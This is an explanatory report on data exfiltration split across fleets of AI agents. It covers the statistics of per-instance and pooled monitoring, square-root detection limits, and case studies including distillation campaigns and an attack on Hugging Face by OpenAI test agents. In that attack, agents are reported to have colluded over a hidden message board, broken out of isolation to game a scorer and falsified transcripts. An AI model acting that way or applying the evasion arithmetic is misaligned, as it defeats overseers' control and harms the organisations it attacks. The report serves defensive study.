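# Data leaks split across many AI agent instances, and whether fleet-wide monitoring can detect them

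## What is a leak split across many AI agent instances?

A leak split across many AI agent instances is an unauthorised release of data in which many running copies of an AI agent each send out a small part of the data. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. Suppose a software company runs 10,000 copies of a coding agent, and each normally uploads about 2 MB a day of changed code, search queries and requests to outside services. One day every copy uploads 2.01 MB. The additional 10 KB is equivalent to a few pages of text and would not stand out to someone checking a single copy. Together, the copies have sent out an extra 100 MB, enough to hold a sizeable code repository.

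The upload figures are invented, but fleets of this size exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents working at the same time on one problem in the mathematics of fluids. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine with no internet access, and could reach only the model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the agents' actions separately. That arrangement suits a mathematical proof, but an operator cannot seal off an agent so thoroughly if its job is to fetch web pages or deal with customers.

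An *instance* is one running copy of an AI agent, with its own tools and its own context (the text the model is working from). A *session* is one continuous piece of work or conversation by an instance, usually without memory of earlier sessions. The *fleet* is all the instances that one organisation runs or serves, including those that customers use through their accounts. *Egress* is data leaving a system over the network, and most of it is legitimate. Illegitimate egress is called *exfiltration*, which *Appendix A List of Acronyms* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines as "the unauthorized transfer of information from an information system". Defenders look for exfiltration in *telemetry*, the records a system keeps of its own activity: network flows, tool calls, logins and transcripts.

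### How a monitor sets its limit

A *per-instance monitor* judges one instance or session at a time. It compares new activity with a *baseline*, the range of behaviour that the operator treats as normal. *Per Host Download-Upload Ratio Analysis*, from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues methods of attack and defence, describes a version for ordinary computers. The monitor measures how much a machine downloads and uploads over a fixed window of three hours to a week, and works out the machine's usual ratio. It raises an alert when the ratio in a new window differs from the usual one by more than a set threshold.

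The threshold is hard to set. For containers, the isolated software environments where operators often run agents, MITRE's *Detect Excessive or Unauthorized Bandwidth Usage for Botnet, Proxyjacking, or Scanning Purposes* (2025) recommends a baseline that reflects the application's purpose and normal traffic. Its example for cloud machines treats outbound traffic above the 90th percentile as a warning sign. Used alone, that cut-off flags one time window in ten by definition, so a fleet of 10,000 would produce 1,000 alerts per window.

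To do better, the operator has to know how much harmless behaviour varies. The usual measure is the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance between a measurement and the average. Suppose each coding agent's daily uploads average 2 MB with a standard deviation of 0.5 MB. If the uploads follow a bell curve, they fall between 1.5 and 2.5 MB on about two days in three. A limit three standard deviations above the average, at 3.5 MB, then flags about one harmless day in 740. With 10,000 instances, that means 13 or 14 false alarms every day. The 10 KB leaked by each instance is a fiftieth of a standard deviation, so it raises the expected number of alarms across all the instances by less than one a day.

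Real agent traffic varies more than this example. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs that produced 104 GB of traffic, or about 33 MB per run counting both directions. Runs that built code and similar products averaged about 65 MB, while runs that assessed scientific evidence averaged about 10 MB. Agent sessions may also be upload-heavy more often than human ones. In a small test for *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026), 4 of 60 agent sessions were unusually heavy on uploads and none of the human sessions were. The paper also cites Cisco figures of 9% for agents and 0.5% for humans. The researchers generated the test traffic themselves, so the test is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

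An operator can narrow the normal range by keeping separate baselines for different circumstances. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested such baselines on database and network traffic and found that they had to account for the hour of the day. Otherwise, nightly backups set off false alarms and widened the normal range so much that real spikes in copying fell within it.

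A monitor's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its *recall* is the share of real attacks it catches. When attacks are rare, a monitor can have high accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, despite low recall. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing traffic detectors on 209 agent runs, 20 of them malicious, and all 13 were more than 90% accurate. But a detector that flagged nothing would have been right about 189 of the 209 runs, or 90.4%. One of the 13 had that same accuracy and caught only 3 of the 20 malicious runs. A better one caught 17 and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs.

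Two false alarms in 189 harmless runs is equivalent to over 100 in every 10,000. *When Agents Look Like Beacons* (Sohail, 2026) notes that on a busy network even a small error rate can produce so many alerts that the detector becomes useless. Operators therefore have good reason to set limits high, but a small leak can then stay below the limit.

### What can be divided

The simplest way to split a leak is to divide the data. Intruders did this long before AI agents existed. MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017) lists many groups and programs that send stolen files out in pieces, sometimes to stay below the transfer size that triggers an alert. If all the pieces leave from one machine, that machine's records still show the total. In a fleet, a different instance can send each piece, so no single instance's total has to look unusual.

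An attacker can also split the task of obtaining the data across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example with four sessions: one lists files, another reads a configuration file, a third summarises the credentials in it, and the last sends a "report" to an outside address. To a safeguard that starts afresh with each session, each one looks like routine office work. The volume of data hardly matters, since the whole secret may leave in one short message. The evidence is in the connection between the sessions, which a defender has to look for in transcripts and tool calls.

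A leak can also be spread over time. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) describes a detector for data hidden in DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses. The detector collected data every 15 minutes and judged 24 collections together, a window of six hours. That was long enough to catch, for example, ten credit card numbers leaked over the same period, but a slower leak would need a longer window.

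Leaking slowly also has a drawback for the thief, because the data can take years to get out. One instance that leaks 10 KB a day needs 27 years to send 100 MB, whereas 10,000 instances leaking at the same rate need one day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast for *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it. If 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights at once, the theft may be over before anyone can step in. A leak that takes days or weeks gives staff time to respond, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

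### How such a leak could come about

Similar traffic can have quite different causes, and the cause affects where a defender should look.

The most familiar case is an outsider with many accounts at a company that offers AI agents to the public. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe how attackers spread a harmful task over user accounts so that each transcript looks innocent, while the usual safety monitor scores one transcript at a time. Their experiments concern cyberattacks in general, but data theft can take the same form, and real campaigns have used thousands of accounts or instances. The instances do what their users ask, and the link between the accounts reveals the plan.

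A different kind of leak comes from a compromised serving machine, the computer that holds the model's weights, runs the model and returns its replies. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls such a machine and hides fragments of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. This attack doesn't require the model to misbehave, and the provider can't simply block the channel, because the replies are the service it sells.

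Planted instructions can also make an honest agent leak data. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an agent with access to a company's internal documents reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends internal data to the attacker. The demonstration used one agent, but if thousands of instances read the same page, each could leak whatever data was in its context, and the attacker would never need an account.

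Finally, agents may coordinate without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a hard security test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Investigators, including the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had opened a channel to one another, and that 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, so the case is evidence about coordination more than about dividing up a secret.

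It is debatable how spontaneous that was. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* notes that nobody prompted the agents to form teams, but that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them tools for sending messages and encouraging them to reach goals together. A split leak may not require coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that quirks which are harmless in one agent could compound into an unwanted result across many. One such quirk would be a habit of pasting slightly too much context into outside requests, which could add up to a leak that nobody intended.

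### Why the size of the secret matters

Whatever the cause, the size of each instance's share depends heavily on what is leaked. The table divides three secrets equally among 10,000 instances and compares each share with the 33 MB of traffic in the average run that Li and colleagues recorded.

| Secret | Total size | Share per instance | Compared with an average run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 bits | Most instances need send nothing |
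| Code repository | 100 MB | 10 KB | 0.03% of the traffic |
| Weights of a large model | 1 TB | 100 MB | Three times the traffic |

Splitting a 32-byte key evenly across 10,000 instances would give each about 0.03 of a bit, which is impossible to send. In practice, 256 instances could send one bit each while the other 9,744 sent nothing, or one instance could send the entire key, which is shorter than many web addresses. Counting bytes won't detect such a leak, even across the whole fleet, because the total is still only 32 bytes. A defender has to recognise the key itself or notice who had access to it.

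The weights are at the other extreme. In the invented coding fleet, an extra 100 MB is 50 times an instance's normal daily upload and far over its 3.5 MB limit, so the thief would also have to spread the theft over time. At 10 KB per instance per day, 1 TB takes 27 years. At half a megabyte it takes 200 days, but that adds one standard deviation to each instance's uploads and raises the number of alarms from 13 or 14 a day to about 230. A leak of this size would be easier to hide in the traffic of machines that serve a model to the public. Rinberg and colleagues put the ordinary traffic in and out of a provider's data centres at often hundreds of gigabytes a day, so 1 TB may be only a few days' worth.

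The code repository falls between the two. Each 10 KB share is lost in its instance's daily variation, but the full 100 MB might show up in the fleet's combined records. Detecting it there requires a *fleet monitor*, a detector that combines evidence from many instances or sessions before flagging a leak. Not every organisation has one. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a customer-service operation with 45 agents in three departments, where each department has its own monitoring system and team. A pattern running across all three could go unnoticed because every agent looks normal to the team watching it.

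A fleet monitor's simplest method is *pooling*, combining measurements from many instances into one statistic, which strengthens signals too weak to see in any one instance. Pooling helps little against a stolen key, or against a task divided so that hardly any data moves. Other methods combine records to find pieces of the secret, shared destinations and accounts, or a plan that runs through several sessions. How much of the lost signal does each recover, and for which kinds of leak?

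## What did real multi-instance campaigns leave in the logs?

Between August 2025 and September 2026, companies disclosed four kinds of campaign that used many AI instances at once. Rival AI developers copied Claude's abilities through thousands of accounts. OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face. A spying operation used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations. A poisoned software package used AI tools on developers' machines to search for secrets.

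These campaigns were all noticed, and there is no evidence that any attacker sized each instance's share to stay below a known limit. The campaigns are good evidence of how defenders connect scattered records, but much weaker evidence of how often defenders fail to connect them.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

A developer can copy much of what a stronger model can do, without access to its weights, by training a weaker model on its outputs. This is called *distillation*, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they collected more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4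 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

The developers divided the collection among the accounts, and a single request revealed little. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which an honest customer might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

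The clues linking the accounts differed by developer. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic then used request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to link, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and shared infrastructure, and checked the timing of the activity against the company's public product plans.

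Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are more useful for detection than the other clues because they can link accounts before anyone suspects them. A match with an employee's profile mainly identifies who is behind accounts that already look suspicious. Anthropic does not say in what order it found these clues.

It also gives little information on how long the links took to establish. The exception is MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic caught while it was still running and before the resulting model came out. Anthropic saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

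*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a later, larger case, in which Anthropic sent a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The letter was dated 10 June (Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*), so Anthropic had made the link within five days of the end of that period. But *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, gives a count of over 151 million for May to July.

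If the June count was complete, more than 122 million of those exchanges took place after 5 June. The published totals could mean either that the campaign grew enormously after Anthropic identified it, or that Anthropic later recognised earlier traffic it had missed.

Some evidence supports the first. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. DeepSeek came back after the February disclosure. Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to it in 14 days of July, about 80 times its February total. Linking the accounts let Anthropic ban them, but it could not recall the replies those accounts had collected, and new accounts soon replaced the banned ones.

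#### Where account links mislead

Accounts that share infrastructure may serve different purposes. Chinese developers often reach Claude through resellers, and Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed with unrelated customers' requests. Uren lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists among the resellers' customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the electronics company. A defender who groups accounts by payment method or network address may therefore find a reseller, but still has to work out which of its customers are working together.

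Alibaba's system added the same fixed prompt to every request, so Anthropic could look for that prompt across accounts.

Buying old conversations leaves even less in the logs to connect. Resellers often save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts from outside data vendors. The people who wrote those prompts may have had no part in the plan to train on them, and the buyer doesn't need a Claude account.

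Anthropic made these attributions itself. Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the June letter or the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that CNBC got no reply from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Google has published its own tracker of such attacks. That makes the general practice more credible, but does not confirm the number of accounts Anthropic reported.

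### Three alerts at OpenAI

The security test behind the Hugging Face incident, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to OpenAI to examine the records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents made contact and posted over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Of these agents, 700 joined the attack.

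Some agents looked for credentials, others reused them to fetch data, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

The board was in an internal store from which agents downloaded software packages. All of them had permission to use the store, so a visit to it was unremarkable. But in one message that METR reproduces, an agent addresses another by name and asks it to share details of its research. Anyone who opened that record would have seen that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. The amount of material was a harder problem. METR's team had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

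#### What the responders concluded

OpenAI's technical report dates the first posts on an earlier board to May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Three automated alerts followed.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan that checks many machines for a way in. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The responders had linked the instances to each other eleven days before the board that METR studied was created, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

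The second alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the package store the night before. Responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and added programs, and concluded that the store had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

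On 19 July, a tool flagged unusual requests to the systems that manage identities and permissions. Responders connected them to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down. Hugging Face had announced a break-in three days earlier, but the alert contained nothing linking the requests to that break-in.

The three alerts concerned a scan, an outage and strange permission requests, and none measured how much data the agents were moving. In June, the problem was more a decision about what the evidence meant than a lack of evidence, and a better detector alone would not have changed that decision.

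#### One login for many agents

OpenAI had given agents in many separate workloads the same login for the package store. Investigators normally use logins to sort activity by user, but when thousands of agents share one, investigators have to tell them apart by other means, such as their transcripts, the times of their actions or the names they gave themselves in messages. OpenAI does not report how much this slowed its responders. It removed the shared login from new research workloads after the July outage.

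Sorting the agents by task would probably have identified a large share of those involved, because the same unsolved tasks had led them to look for help. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group.

Investigators also need to know whether they can trust the transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The falsified records showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. METR published without having seen OpenAI's report and did not try to confirm it.

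#### How two companies found one incident

Hugging Face had discovered the break-in through its own security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that a language model sorts these alerts and that a correlation among several signals exposed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face could see many short-lived sandboxes but did not know whose model was running in them.

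The two companies spoke on 17 July without realising they had the same problem. OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

Three exact matches linked OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had found an account on an outside storage service where the agents kept tools and stolen material. Its files contained Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the network name of OpenAI's package store, in its own investigation. Finding these matches required comparing the two companies' records, but it didn't require a statistical baseline.

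By then, nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems, 23 days since the first automated alert, and about eight weeks since staff first saw the earlier board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) stresses that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

OpenAI's later tests suggest that many of the agents' actions in the incident were suspicious enough to catch individually, without a fleet monitor. OpenAI ran a model that reviews risky tool calls before they go ahead, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI already knew what it was looking for when it produced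 both results. Fleet-wide records were more important for establishing how many agents had taken part and where the stolen data had gone.

### A spying campaign in plausible pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

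The attackers' software gave separate Claude instances small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and combined the results across many sessions. Each job could pass for legitimate work, especially because the attackers claimed to be testing security for honest clients. Each instance received only its own part of the attack, which the software tracked as a whole. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

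Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection in mid-September 2025. This is less specific than the claim people sometimes make that investigators solved the case by linking sessions. The phrase could refer to a pattern across sessions or to one account that had been too busy for too long. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, faster than a person could work, and monitoring a single account might have been enough to detect that.

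Anthropic clearly joined records as part of its investigation after detecting the campaign. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected. It does not give a start date for the campaign, so the delay before detection is unknown, but it was long enough for some of the break-ins to succeed and for Claude to extract data.

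Two other measurements might help a defender. Anthropic compared how much data went into Claude with how much text came out, and took the large difference as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person. It also used the pace and pattern of requests to estimate how much of the work Claude was doing alone. Anthropic reports both as findings of the investigation, so neither shows what would have triggered an alert.

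Anthropic responded by improving its cyberattack detectors and starting work on new ways to investigate large, distributed operations. However, it could see only activity on its own service, and the attackers' software combined the results elsewhere, so Anthropic had to infer the plan from the requests that passed through Claude.

### A repository name shared by the victims

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If the developer had an AI command-line tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, the script prompted it to help with the search. The attack, known as "s1ngularity", did not involve a fleet under one organisation's control.

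The script then created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the findings to it. GitHub is a site where developers store and share code, so an employer's network log would show a familiar user sending a small file to a familiar service.

The repository names all began with "s1ngularity-repository", so a simple search of GitHub found more than a thousand of them. Developers reported the attack within hours. npm removed the malicious versions, and GitHub took down the repositories the next day. But the uploads had been public until then, and attackers later used stolen GitHub credentials to expose private repositories as well.

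This was the quickest of the four to link, and the link depended on the attackers giving every upload the same label in a place anyone could search. GitHub could see uploads from all the infected machines, while an employer looking only at its own traffic might have had one infected machine and nothing to compare it with. Each machine also leaked its owner's secrets rather than part of a shared secret, so a single upload could be damaging even if nobody found the others.

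### How thinly did the campaigns spread their activity?

The distillation campaigns offer the best chance to measure this, because Anthropic published the number of exchanges and accounts for several of them. Dividing exchanges by accounts gives a rough daily average per account. The table includes Zhipu, another Chinese developer, whose figure covers only the exchanges that Anthropic counted passing through one processing system.

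| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

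Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described two warning signs to CNBC, according to Adevărul: accounts that send thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and large numbers of new accounts that appear at the same time. The first sign would pick out Alibaba's accounts at their peak but would be far less useful against Moonshot's. Moonshot's campaign involved hundreds of thousands of requests, but its accounts averaged about six relayed requests a day, fewer than many ordinary customers send. A few accounts may have been much busier than average, and the accounts may also have carried other traffic.

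The low average may not have been an attempt to stay under a limit. Resellers have other reasons to keep thousands of accounts, such as replacing those that Anthropic bans.

The other campaigns spread their activity less thinly. The espionage group sent requests at machine speed, and each computer in the Nx attack uploaded whatever the script had found. Among the OpenAI agents, a single workload encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them all to one public dataset. Under the invented coding fleet's limit of 3.5 MB a day, one part of about 3.2 MB would have passed on its own, but the five together would have gone far over because they came from the same workload. Another agent downloaded a private 731 MB file in one piece.

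None of the companies published how many harmless accounts or sessions it wrongly flagged, and none can know how many campaigns it missed, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate or recall from these cases. To measure them, a researcher would have to add a leak of known size to harmless traffic, spread it evenly over a known number of instances, and count the catches and false alarms.

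## How can every instance look normal while the fleet leaks, and how much does pooling recover?

We can use arithmetic to predict much of what such an experiment would find. Suppose a fleet has N instances whose daily uploads vary independently, each around a known average with standard deviation σ. Every instance then starts leaking an extra amount ε each day.

On a single instance, uploads rise by only ε/σ standard deviations, however many other instances are leaking too.

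In the fleet's total, the leaked shares all push the same way and add Nε. The ordinary variation grows more slowly, because on any day some instances upload more than usual and others less, and the differences partly cancel. For independent quantities the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The total therefore has variance Nσ² and standard deviation √N·σ. Dividing the leak by that standard deviation gives the shift in the total:

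Nε / (√N·σ) = √N · ε/σ

With 10,000 instances, √N is 100, so the pooled leak is 100 times larger relative to the noise than the leak on any one instance.

### A leak of 5 GB a day

If 10,000 instances, busier than the coding agents in the earlier example, have a standard deviation of 5 MB a day and each leaks 0.5 MB, each leak is a tenth of a standard deviation.

With the earlier limit of three standard deviations above the average, the operator again sees about 13.5 false alarms a day before the leak starts. The leak, which totals 5 GB a day, raises each instance's average by a tenth of a standard deviation. Daily alarms rise to about 18.7, roughly five more than usual.

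The fleet's total has a standard deviation of 100 × 5 MB, or 500 MB, so a 5 GB leak raises it by ten standard deviations. A three-sigma limit on the total would raise a false alarm about once every two years and almost never miss this leak.

A better rule for judging single instances would not close the gap, because one day's uploads from one instance don't contain enough evidence. A monitor makes two kinds of error, false alarms and misses, and the sum of their probabilities is 1 for a monitor that guesses at random. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses a standard inequality that limits how far any test can lower this sum. For a bell curve shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, the sum can't fall below 0.95.

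Pooling has limits too. The leak that opened the report, 10 KB from each of 10,000 coding agents, adds 100 MB to a total whose standard deviation is 50 MB. That shift of two standard deviations would cross a three-sigma limit on about one day in six. If the leak continued for nine days, adding the days together would increase the shift to six standard deviations. Extra days help in the same way as extra instances, if the days are also independent.

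### Why adding measurements beats counting alarms

An operator with 10,000 per-instance monitors might pool their results by counting alarms. In the 5 GB example, the leak raises the expected count by about 5. The count's standard deviation is about 3.7, so it shifts by 1.4 standard deviations, compared with ten for the total.

The rest of the signal is lost because an alarm records only whether an instance crossed its limit. On an average day of the leak, 9,981 instances stay below their limits and together send 99.8% of the stolen data, but counting alarms discards their measurements.

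Moving the cut-off to the middle of the normal range recovers most of the lost signal. On a harmless day, about 5,000 instances upload more than their own average, with a standard deviation of 50. The leak raises that number to roughly 5,398, a shift of about eight standard deviations. This cut-off therefore preserves about four fifths of the pooled signal even if the operator can keep only one bit per instance per day, perhaps because of privacy or limited storage.

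### How the unnoticed total grows with the fleet

A leak of 0.5 MB from one instance is equally hard to detect on that instance whether the fleet has a hundred instances or a million. Under per-instance monitoring, the total that can leak unnoticed therefore grows in proportion to N. Under pooling, √N·ε/σ must stay small for the leak to go unnoticed, so each instance's share must shrink as the fleet grows, and the total grows only in proportion to √N. The table compares a leak of 0.5 MB per instance with one that moves the fleet's total by one standard deviation. A three-sigma limit on the total would catch the second leak on only about 2% of days.

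| Instances | Leaked per day at 0.5 MB each | Leaked per day at one standard deviation of the total | Share per instance in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 MB | 50 MB | 500 KB |
| 10,000 | 5 GB | 500 MB | 50 KB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 GB | 5 GB | 5 KB |

Pooling helps little with a hundred instances but a great deal with a million. It never reduces the amount of data that can leak unnoticed to zero, and a larger fleet can still leak more unnoticed than a smaller one.

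### The square-root law

Researchers found the same pattern in steganography, the practice of hiding data inside ordinary-looking files such as photographs. *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2006) describes a suspect who spreads hidden data over many pictures, and an investigator whose detector is too unreliable to convict anyone based on one picture. The pictures correspond to agent instances, and the detector's readings correspond to the instances' uploads.

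Ker assumed that the number of pictures is fixed and known, that all have the same capacity, and that the readings are independent and centred on zero when nothing is hidden. Hidden data raises a reading without changing the shape of its errors. Ker compared several ways of combining the readings, including counting the positive ones, averaging them all, and a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better a model with hidden data fits the readings than a model without it. If the readings have a finite variance, the amount the suspect can hide at a constant risk of detection grows as the square root of the number of pictures against all three methods.

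Tens of millions of trial detections on a collection of 14,000 photographs agreed with the theory. Detection was poor with 10 pictures when the hidden data took up 1% of their total capacity, with 100 pictures at 0.3%, and with 1,000 pictures at 0.1%. At each percentage, it improved rapidly with more pictures. The number of pictures times the square of the percentage is nearly the same in all three cases, as the law predicts. If the share in each picture is ten times smaller, the investigator needs a hundred times as many pictures to detect the data equally well.

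In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested whether the law also holds for the size of a single file. They measured how easily four detection methods found payloads of various sizes in files of various sizes, and the results closely followed a square-root law.

Bash and colleagues proved a version for radio, in which a sender transmits to a receiver while a watcher tries to tell whether there is any transmission. In n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably get on the order of √n bits through while the watcher does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n grows either the watcher detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode it reliably. The proof assumes independent bell-curve noise of constant strength at both the receiver and the watcher. It also assumes that the sender and receiver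 share a long enough secret in advance, though the watcher may know everything else about their method.

These laws have the same form because of how evidence accumulates. *Relative entropy* measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are. For a small change of size ε, it is proportional to ε² (for a bell curve whose average shifts, it is ε²/2σ²). Over N independent observations, it adds up to Nε²/2σ². To keep that sum constant as N grows, ε has to shrink like 1/√N, so the total Nε grows only like √N. This argument covers every possible test, so below the √N level the defender can't reliably detect the leak by choosing a better statistic for the same measurements.

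The version closest to network monitoring concerns packets, the small units in which networks carry data. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) showed that someone can insert on the order of √N extra packets into a stream of N without being detected, but not more. For the simplest kind of random traffic, the watcher's best test is to compare the number of packets with the expected number. If a link normally carries a million packets in some period, the count varies by about a thousand. The theorem assumes that the watcher knows the normal timing statistics, that the gaps between packets are independent, and that the watcher cannot check who sent each packet. An operator that can trace packets to particular tasks has more information than the watcher in this model.

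#### What later work changed

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple proof of the square root law for files made of independent random bits and lists several refinements. One of these, *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009), extends the law to files in which each element depends on the one before it, so the law is compatible with dependence that fades quickly. Another refinement is that the secret the recipient uses to find the hidden message must grow at least in proportion to that message, or the hider loses the law's protection.

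The law also isn't always an exact square root. In steganography without channel noise, √n changes can carry on the order of √n·log n bits, because the choice of where to make them also conveys information. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) models senders and watchers with different detectors. In that model, both the growth exponent and the constant multiplier can fall, whichever side has the better detector.

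*A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that the law can't be used as it stands, because a smooth image hides data much less well than a textured one of the same size. Agent traffic also varies widely between kinds of work, so an operator should compare each instance with others doing the same kind of task, and give steady instances more weight than erratic ones when adding up the evidence.

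Cases where the hidden amount grows in proportion to n are more serious. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking square-root results "with a pinch of salt" because some models allow proportional growth, and it attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about what is realistic. If the hider can exactly reproduce the distribution of normal material, no statistical test can detect the hidden data. Filler and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for complicated material such as digital media, because neither the hider nor the detector knows that distribution perfectly.

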